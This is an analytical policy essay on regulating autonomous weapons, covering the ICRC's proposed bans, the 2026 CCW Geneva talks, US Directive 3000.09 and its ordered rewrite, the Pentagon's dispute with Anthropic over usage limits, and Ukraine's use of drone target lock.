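The position paper leaves ethics aside, but the ICRC's summary of its concerns adds that handing life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of the people using force and the dignity of the people it is used against. In JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an ICRC expert objects that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president also raised the moral objection in a joint appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN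 and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

Soldiers may kill in war, but a soldier can recognise the target as a human being and decide to hold fire. A drone that matches a heat pattern to a profile does neither. On this view, something is wrong with the killing even if the drone never makes a mistake, so no improvement in accuracy would answer the objection.

People who reject the argument point out that artillery crews rarely see the people they kill, and that it makes little difference to the dead. A defender can reply that someone at least decided to fire at that place at that moment. This is true of most shelling, but the argument seems to need fuller recognition of the person killed. Dignity also does not explain very well why, under the ICRC's proposal, a drone could select a tank and kill the crew inside but could not select the soldier walking beside it. The legal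 argument explains this better, because a tank's status is more stable than a soldier's. The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines likewise does not ban mines designed to destroy vehicles.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents a person. This ban would be fairly simple to apply to drones. It would bar any drone from searching for a human shape or body heat. It would plausibly also cover a drone that homes on a soldier's handheld radio, since the signal stands in for whoever is carrying it. A video-steered drone could still chase a soldier across a field, because a person would be choosing the target.

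### The expert group's report and the Geneva conference

States discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. The CCW works by consensus, so in practice any party can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts was asked to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

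The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, safeguards from development through to use, and measures on responsibility. The group recommended that the coming conference endorse them and decide by consensus how the work should continue, but it did not recommend treaty negotiations. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes, some of them fundamental.

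The December 2025 text limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, but the July 2026 draft report dropped this limit and contained no ban on targeting people. The ICRC asked for both the limit and the ban, but still called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. It evidently preferred to start with an incomplete text and strengthen it later.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. JURIST reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The main proposal was a mandate to negotiate one by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Halfway through the week, the campaign published its count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument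 or being open to negotiating one. The campaign's older figure of 130 is larger than the number of CCW parties, so it must include countries outside the convention.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Its delegate had told the preparatory meeting that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

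*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold plainly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so the account of how the text changed is more reliable than the account of anyone's motives. By Thursday evening all the key phrases were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The Russian delegation had reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

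Much of the reaction focused on the change of verb, but the earlier draft had not promised a treaty either. The loss of the reference to prohibitions and restrictions may prove at least as important, because supporters now have no agreed content in the mandate to insist on. The expert group will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, defended the mandate as "a significant step forward" in a foreign ministry statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST also reports the Swiss argument that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The defence has some merit, since the experts previously had to list elements of an instrument and must now draft it. The ICRC (2026) nevertheless regretted the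 lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision would delay a ban on weapons that target people. Any state that could block a treaty in 2026 can still block one in 2028.

### Whether anyone could verify the rules

An inspector can count missiles, but cannot tell from a drone's exterior whether its software selects targets, as the public uncertainty about LUCAS shows.

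The ICRC's position paper relies first on states' legal reviews of their own weapons and proposes no inspection system. The ICRC concedes that these reviews are not enough, partly because states disagree about what the law already requires. In their draft, the experts also asked for weapons to be traceable and explainable, which could help an investigator reconstruct a strike if the state concerned cooperated.

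Most of the law of war works without inspectors. Nobody checks in advance that a gun crew will spare civilians, and the CCW protocol that bans blinding lasers has no inspection system. Clear rules still affect what armies buy and how they train, and they give military lawyers a definite standard to cite. Outsiders could also find some evidence in wreckage, as they have with Russia's Shaheds. A drone with a camera and computer but no radio would at least raise the question of whether a person had marked the target, though proving that no one had would usually take the attacker's own records. The proposed rules would therefore do much more to guide states that intend to comply than to expose one that intends to cheat.

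### Whether a treaty would work without the main users

Russia and the United States both use one-way attack drones, and their opposition in Geneva suggests that neither would join a treaty soon. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that states which still value international law should go ahead without them. It also describes a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any state can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of parties (at least 65) agree, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. Before November, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That is barely enough, and some of them might hesitate to call for a conference over American and Russian opposition.

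Support is wider outside the CCW, although the wording there commits states to less. Asia Times cites the 156 states that voted in November 2025 for a UN General Assembly resolution on the concerns these weapons raise. That vote recognised a problem, which is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon.

The ICRC's main precedents are the bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. Most states agreed to ban the mines in 1997, after deciding that the CCW's restrictions were too weak. Several military powers stayed out, but the number of mine victims still fell greatly. The laser ban was the more complete success, because states agreed to it before any army had fielded the weapons, so none had to give them up. That precedent fits drones that hunt people better than it fits radar-homing drones, which armed forces have had for decades. It also becomes less relevant as development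 continues, and Stop Killer Robots already describes autonomous weapons as deployed in Ukraine.

The mine treaty also shows that threatened states may abandon a ban if they think the weapon would help them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty, citing the danger from Russia. Governments in the same position would face similar pressure to abandon limits on drones, particularly if Russian jamming regularly cut the links between operators and their drones and Russia had accepted no limits of its own.

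## The case for leaving the level of human judgement to commanders

A warship's crew may have less than a minute to stop incoming missiles, and if a person had to approve every shot, some missiles would probably get through. An operator whose drone is circling over a town usually has longer to look, and a mistake there is much more likely to kill civilians. The United States argues that no single rule on human control suits both situations. It would hold commanders to the existing law of war and let the human role vary with the weapon and its use. It calls this "appropriate levels of human judgment".

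### Why a fixed rule might misfire

A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" exists. The right level can differ even between functions of one weapon, so a drone might sensibly navigate by itself while a person chooses its target. The *Defense Primer* adds that judgement does not require manual control, since it also covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who studies an isolated radar site for a week, confirms that nobody lives nearby and then launches a radar-homing drone has arguably exercised more judgement than a tired operator who steers a drone into a vehicle after a two-second look.

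Existing law also applies however autonomous the weapon is. Commanders must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and American lawyers separately review whether each new weapon could be used lawfully at all. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) dates this practice to 1974. On this view, a treaty would either repeat existing law or forbid some attacks that are lawful today.

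The ICRC's proposed limit on civilian presence could even increase the danger to civilians, by giving commanders a legal reason to choose a weapon more likely to kill them. If a caretaker lived beside an air-defence radar, for example, the limit would rule out attacking the radar with a small radar-homing drone. It would not rule out a much larger cruise missile, because a planner entered the missile's coordinates.

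A fixed rule can also require too little. If the rule is that a person must approve each attack, an operator who presses "approve" every few seconds while barely looking at the screen complies with it.

States interpret existing law differently, as the ICRC points out, and the argument is weakest where it assumes that they agree. Commanders from two countries could launch the same drone over the same town with quite different ideas of what the law requires. A flexible standard therefore needs procedures that define what it means in practice.

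### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the American procedures. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It never defines that phrase, but it also sets more specific requirements.

Realistic tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intend. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

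The directive's limits on time and area resemble the ICRC's, but it lets the commander decide, within the law, what kinds of target to attack and whether to use the weapon where civilians are present. It does not forbid a weapon from selecting people as targets.

Weapons that select their own targets normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets, the operating environment or the expected enemy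 countermeasures restarts the process.

The directive exempts from senior review weapons meant to strike only what an operator has selected. It also exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects rather than people, and similar systems that protect uncrewed vehicles. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which can include jamming. The directive thus already reflects the contrast between the ship and the town, since a ship's automatic defences can skip the review but an attack drone that picks its own target cannot. The directive does not apply to manually guided munitions, so it may not cover a drone that an operator flies by hand all the way to impact.

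The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", though the waiver does not cover the testing rules or the requirement for appropriate judgement. The waiver could still matter a great deal, since nearly every commander in a war can point to an urgent need.

These rules allow the human role to change without any change to the aircraft. Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Supporters of flexibility can fairly cite this as a force choosing more supervision than the technology requires. The force could later choose less, although American commanders would need senior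 approval before using such a drone in an autonomous attack mode.

### What happens when communications fail

The 2023 text has no separate rule for a weapon that loses its link. It lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the chance and consequences of failure. A weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the attack or get further input from an operator, so if it has also lost its link, it must end the attack.

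A drone that loses its link does not have to stop for that reason alone if a person has already chosen its target. If it starts looking for its own target once contact drops, it has an autonomous mode, which would need approval from senior officials, who could grant it.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from attacking targets selected after communications were lost. The practical difference may be small, because a drone that did so would count as autonomous under the 2023 definitions and go to senior review. But designers now have to work this out from the definitions instead of following a direct instruction.

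Spoofing is harder to deal with, because nothing triggers a drone to stop if it leaves its approved area undetected. The directive calls for AI that can withstand spoofing, but it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without giving a figure for what is acceptable.

### Whether "appropriate" permits anything

Critics object that it is impossible to fail an undefined standard. The Pentagon wrote the phrase, interprets it and can rewrite it. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate.

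The usual reply is that the law of war already depends on words like this. Proportionality forbids "excessive" harm without giving a number, and precaution requires "feasible" care. These duties still set limits, because lawyers can ask what a reasonable commander would have done. The phrase in the directive also comes with conditions that a real weapon could fail to meet. A drone that might wander across a province until its fuel ran out would breach the limits on time and area, and one whose operators could not tell whether it was searching or attacking would breach the rule on controls.

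This is a good answer as far as the text goes. But "excessive" and "feasible" get their meaning partly from published judgments and inquiries, and the Pentagon conducts its reviews in private. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who refused to discuss the review of "any particular weapon system". DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department was still disclosing little in 2026. Outsiders therefore do not know which drones have been reviewed, or whether officials have ever refused one.

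Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. It also noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been active in American drone strikes. People who view the policy more favourably agree that it is mostly procedural. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, saw the 2023 revision as clarification without substantial change. The experts and advocates who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision had turned a vague review into one that officials could carry out, without adding major limits on development.

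Congress has better access to information than the public. By law the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and about any waiver. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These duties make it harder for officials to interpret "appropriate" more loosely without Congress noticing, but they don't help a foreign government find out what an American drone in its airspace may do.

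Official descriptions have not made the policy clearer. A defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". But *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, had noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not contain the phrase either, and it expressly provides for approving weapons that select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".

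### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over who should set limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon rejected the company's limits on 27 February and took what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. A federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay on 8 April, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum.

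A contractual limit of this kind is a fixed rule, and the government's objection to fixed rules is stronger when a private company writes them. Voters can replace a president but not a supplier's executives, and a crew should not find out during an operation that a supplier has disabled its software. However, no company is obliged to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and Anthropic's weapons limit covered only a category that needs special approval under the Pentagon's own policy.

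Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's decision as a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes somewhat further than the evidence supports, since a government can refuse to give a supplier a veto and still apply its own strict rules. But once a contract allows "any lawful use", the main limits left are existing law and the directive, and in June the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

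Language models like Claude can affect a strike without steering a drone. NOTUS describes them as analysing large amounts of data and helping troops find likely targets, including in the war with Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which can select targets and order attacks without further human intervention should count as an autonomous weapon, whatever aircraft it commands. Otherwise the Pentagon could review a drone carefully without reviewing the software that sends it.

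### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI, and for agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It never mentions appropriate levels of human judgement, the directive's central phrase, so it does not settle whether that phrase should stay.

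The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

There is a reasonable case for regularly revising target-recognition models, because suppliers can improve them by retraining them on recent images from the front. But Wood and Hamilton point out that testing one version can take longer than building the next. They oppose cutting back the reviews, because even small changes to training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. They would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that firms could consult them throughout development.

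Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June to warn against weakening the safeguards (Gallego, 2026). Much of the letter concerns American interests. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country's government could close bases or airspace to American forces, and an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. Jamming and spoofing make this kind of manipulation a practical worry for drones. Gallego asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. He asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS reported on the letter that month.

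Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Armed forces have a strong interest in drones that do not attack their own troops, but their interest in protecting foreign civilians is less direct. That is why the risk to bases and alliances is a useful part of Gallego's argument.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton still treated the January 2023 text as current. Officials may have finished a revision without releasing it, but the 2023 text remains the best evidence of American policy.

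The Pentagon has meanwhile pressed ahead with the organisation that would use such weapons. It plans to put its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after the president's order. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly with a provision on keeping human authority over lethal force. The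 Republican majority accepted language that came mainly from Democrats.

According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack, and that a fail-safe allow manual control. The system would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The military would have to log failures and near misses in a central repository, much like the database Deveraux proposed. Yet NOTUS reports that the text does not spell out what human judgement would look like. Both descriptions can be right, because the draft specifies what the machine must allow a person to do, but not how much the person must know about the target or how long they should have to think.

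Read literally, the supervision requirements would be hard to meet with a drone that selects its own target and has no communications link. They could be stricter than the ICRC's proposal, which asks for supervision only where feasible, but much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted them. The draft also supported the technology, urging the department to "maximize uses" of it. The new duties would also be hard to enforce, because the draft would put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking that the weapons work as expected, while the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

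### British, NATO, Australian and Russian standards

Several American allies use similar language. The British, NATO and Australian entries below are based on The Cove, and the Russian entry comes from remarks by Russia's delegate before the CCW conference.

| | Wording or position | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Pentagon directive, 2023 |
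| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight" | Defence ministry publication, 2024 |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | AI principles, 2021, revised 2024 |
| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | Defence AI policy, 2026 |
| Russia | Existing law is enough; each state chooses its own form of human control | Statement at UN talks, 2026 |

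The British position combines elements of both sides. Alongside "appropriate human oversight", the defence ministry's wider policy uses the term treaty supporters prefer, "meaningful human control". The ministry proposes to achieve this control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which gives commanders much the same flexibility as the American standard. The wording may therefore matter less than the procedures behind it.

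Australia has principles but no published operational standard for commanders who receive target recommendations from AI. It did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. According to The Cove, Australian commanders deployed with allies work in practice to whatever standard the ally has built into its targeting software. But they remain answerable under Australian law, so an officer could follow an American procedure correctly and still have to justify the strike against an unwritten standard.

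Russia's stated position is close to the American one. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as an autonomous loitering munition. Just Security reports that it can apparently find, select and attack targets without an operator. It is uncertain how independently the V2U works in combat. CSIS states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, although Russia has come closest, and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. If the V2U does search for targets without an operator over populated areas, the United States would have good reason to object, but Russia could answer that it considers this level of human judgement appropriate.

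## The case for autonomy in the last stage of flight

Ukraine has stronger reasons than most countries to want drones that can finish an attack by themselves. Russia has more soldiers, its jamming regularly cuts the links between Ukrainian operators and their drones, and its own drone units hunt those operators. But the Ukrainian officials and developers who want more autonomy do not all want the same thing.

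There are two claims for autonomy in the last stage of flight, and most of the usual arguments support one much better than the other. The modest claim is that a person should mark the target and the drone should then follow it to impact, with or without a link to its operator. The strong claim is that a drone may find its own targets in an area cleared of civilians. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, sounded closer to the modest claim when he told AP in April 2026 that "it's not about reaching 100% autonomy". That same month Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, called for drones that can identify targets independently, according to Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026). The Cipher Brief describes full drone autonomy as the ultimate objective of the defence minister,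 Mykhailo Fedorov.

### When jamming cuts the link

A small attack drone with no onboard guidance needs an operator to steer it until impact. If the control link breaks, most such drones become, in CSIS's words, "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". The warhead may still be live, and nobody has chosen where it lands. Target lock is meant to prevent this.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that crews using automated navigation often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, some of whom sell this software, and outsiders can't easily check such figures. But even a much smaller improvement would leave fewer failed drones with live warheads in fields and villages. This is probably the best humanitarian argument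 for target lock, and it holds even if a person chooses every target. Its main weakness is that cheaper strikes may lead commanders to order more of them.

Target lock also helps only once someone has marked a target. According to CSIS, the software recognises targets in combat at an average range of about a kilometre. If a drone loses contact five kilometres before that, its operator has not yet marked a target. A drone that fails in its final dive will probably come down near something the operator was already looking at. The danger of a drone crashing in an arbitrary place is therefore greatest before target lock can help. Supporters of the strong claim would let a drone that loses contact this early search for a target, but it could instead return or come down somewhere its crew had chosen beforehand.

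### Fewer operators, farther from the front

According to CSIS, one FPV strike can take three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine is short of all of them. When Fedorov took office, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men of military age were evading mobilisation. The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some have as little as 30 per cent.

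A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Walrus, argues that autonomy would let one operator direct strikes on several targets at once. His comments appear in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. Automation also shortens training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

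With target lock, though, a person still has to find and mark every target, and the software takes over only for the last part of the approach. This allows less skilled pilots to do the job but doesn't greatly increase how much each pilot can do. Large savings in personnel would come from drones that search for targets themselves, or from operators who approve targets faster than they can properly examine them. The shortage of soldiers is therefore mainly an argument for the strong claim.

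Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has made drone operators a priority target, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief. Evacuating a wounded soldier now takes 24 to 72 hours, so a soldier can lose a limb to a treatable wound. Supporters of autonomy argue that a government that can take its soldiers out of this danger has a moral duty to do so.

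Operating from a distance does not always require autonomy, however. Fedorov's nearer goal is for operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, which depends on better communications. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled all of these machines remotely, according to CSIS. In late 2025, remotely controlled ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days. Remote control fails when jamming cuts the link, and target lock lets a distant operator complete an attack that would otherwise fail in its last seconds. This is a good reason to let the drone steer itself, but a weaker reason to let it choose its target.

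### Fear, revenge and fatigue

A machine does not panic under shelling or act out of revenge. The Ukrainian officials CSIS interviewed put more weight on fatigue and stress, which make people slower and more likely to miss things. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk made the stronger claim that an autonomous system "can see the target sooner than a human can".

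Azhnyuk was talking about interceptors that chase other drones in open sky. Targets on the ground are harder. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield trials, AI-assisted drones often missed things human pilots could see, including Russian tanks of the kind used to train the software. Overlooking a tank does not harm a civilian, but it suggests that the software is unreliable at recognising targets.

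The point about revenge has some force. People have used live video to hunt civilians, and a drone that could attack only tanks would be of little use to an operator who wanted to chase a cyclist. Target lock gives no such protection, because an angry operator can mark the cyclist and the drone will follow. Preventing this would take a drone with a restricted list of targets, written by people with better intentions than the operator. A commander who wanted to terrorise a town could load a different list, and the drone's lack of emotion, which rules out revenge, would also rule out refusing the attack.

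### Searching an area cleared of civilians

The strong claim is most convincing for tanks and missile launchers in a strip of land that civilians have left. An operator's approval might add little there, and requiring it could mean losing the target whenever the link failed. Limited to these targets, the claim is close to what the ICRC's proposed treaty would allow. The strong claim differs most from the treaty over soldiers on foot, whom the treaty would not let a weapon select. A reported Ukrainian test in 2024, in which drones without a link killed Russian soldiers, would break that rule.

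Clearing an area of civilians reduces the danger to them fairly well, but does much less to reduce the danger to others who should not be attacked. "Cleared" describes what someone knew before launch, and a resident may have refused to leave or come back to feed the animals. Medics, wounded soldiers and surrendering soldiers remain protected even where there are no civilians. Soldiers in this war do surrender to drones, and CSIS quotes a captured Russian who had seen only drones, and no Ukrainian soldier, until he gave himself up. Someone watching the video could accept that surrender, but a drone searching for soldiers might well attack. Developers and troops on both sides also worry about friendly fire, according to Euromaidan Press.

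### What Ukraine officially permits

Two articles from August 2026 describe a Ukrainian restriction differently. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the country "prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception", which, taken literally, would outlaw most target-lock software. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published two days later by the government outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that defence ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. This version is compatible with target lock, because a crew can verify and mark a target, then leave the steering to software. The Small Wars Journal article may be a garbled account of the same requirement.

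Neither article names, quotes or dates an order, and Ukraine does not appear to have published one. UNITED24 Media adds that the country has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons, and CSIS found in 2025 that it had no formal definition of them. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee who had spoken to several branches of the armed forces said they kept people in the loop because "we don't trust technology yet". Keeping people in the loop therefore seems to be a working practice, possibly backed by internal instructions, that could change as the technology improves.

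The word "interception" is also a difficulty, because it normally means shooting down aircraft. A rule that people must verify every target in an interception would seem to forbid Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, whose designers meant it to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each target. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC that the country had already "partly implemented" autonomous interception in some devices. Either the rule exempts air defence or the two articles describe it imprecisely.

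The closest thing to a published rule is Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet of guidelines for Ukraine's armed forces whose Ukrainian edition dates from December 2025. Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation that trains fighters in the law of war, lists it as training material. The booklet recommends studying and applying the guidelines, and acknowledges that the armed forces lack clear regulations on uncrewed systems. It is good evidence of what Ukrainian soldiers may learn, but not of the rules they must follow.

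Under these guidelines, people must keep meaningful human control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack. Crews should use autonomous systems only where they know how many civilians are present, can monitor the area continuously and can intervene. If a system loses contact, it should return, shut down or make itself harmless. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the strong claim for autonomy under jamming, because supporters want the drone to keep searching when its link fails, and under the guidelines it should stop.

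Target lock probably falls outside these limits, because Geneva Call's definition covers only systems that detect, identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Target lock is harder to reconcile with the booklet's general checklist, which applies to all drones. The checklist requires the operator to keep the final decision to attack, and marking the target arguably satisfies this. But it also requires the crew to be ready to suspend the attack if civilians appear, which the crew cannot do after the link breaks. Under the checklist, a superior commander can authorise a launch even when the crew cannot confirm every point.

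Ukraine's 2025 submission to the United Nations is more cautious than the speeches of some of its officials. It lists the emergence of fully autonomous weapons among the risks to international peace, along with excessive reliance on AI and the hasty use of weapons with "flawed target identification capabilities". It does not mention a prohibition. The public evidence indicates that Ukraine wants a person to choose ground targets and accepts software that steers towards them. It is unclear whether any binding order requires this.

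### How widely crews use target lock

Neither side appears to publish how many of its drones have target lock. The usual module is a chip with software, sometimes with its own camera, and is usually smaller than a bar of soap. Manufacturers can fit it to many kinds of drone. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones in total. The purchase equals about half of one per cent of that output, and "AI-enhanced" may include drones that can navigate by themselves but cannot lock onto a target.

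Use has grown since then. By mid-2026 CSIS described target recognition and navigation assistance as "already routine" in Ukraine. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still pick the target but their drones can increasingly pursue it after that. In August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry let domestic companies train models for autonomous and semi-autonomous drones on its collection of labelled battlefield footage, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026).

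This evidence doesn't show what share of attacks now end under software control. "Routine" could describe tens of thousands of drones or most of the several million that Ukraine buys. But the evidence supports treating target lock as an ordinary weapon feature on both sides, which makes banning it unrealistic in this war.

### Whether a software update turns one claim into the other

A drone with target lock already has a camera, a processor and software that can steer it into an object, so critics worry that an update could let it pick the object too. Small Wars Journal points out that armed forces write rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and then maintain it for years, and that this system was not designed for an update that expands what the equipment can do a week later. The interviewee in GZERO Media described how a Ukrainian unit could make an autonomous weapon by combining one chip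 that recognises targets with another that flies the drone. Units did not use such a drone because the armed forces did not allow it.

One reply is that the step is technically much harder than it sounds. A National Guard programmer known as Jack told Euromaidan Press that systems which search, identify, decide and attack without supervision are "still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale". Such drones need good cameras and more computing power, which add cost and weight to a weapon that can be used only once. Models trained on too few images of snow can perform poorly in it, and Russian crews have painted aircraft and laid tyres on them to defeat recognition software. This reply is fair in 2026, but it offers little reassurance about later years because developers are working on these problems. An army in trouble might also accept a less reliable weapon.

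A better reply is to regulate what the drone does, whatever hardware it carries. The American directive and the ICRC's proposal both do this by requiring a new review after some software changes. Under rules like these, an army could keep target lock but would need new approval before adding a search function. Ukraine's published guidelines recommend technical certification and legal review before combat use, but do not mention repeating them after an update.

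Outsiders would also struggle to detect a change. Ukrainian developers encrypt their drones' software so that Russia cannot copy it, and this would presumably hinder an investigator trying to learn whether a recovered drone could search for targets.

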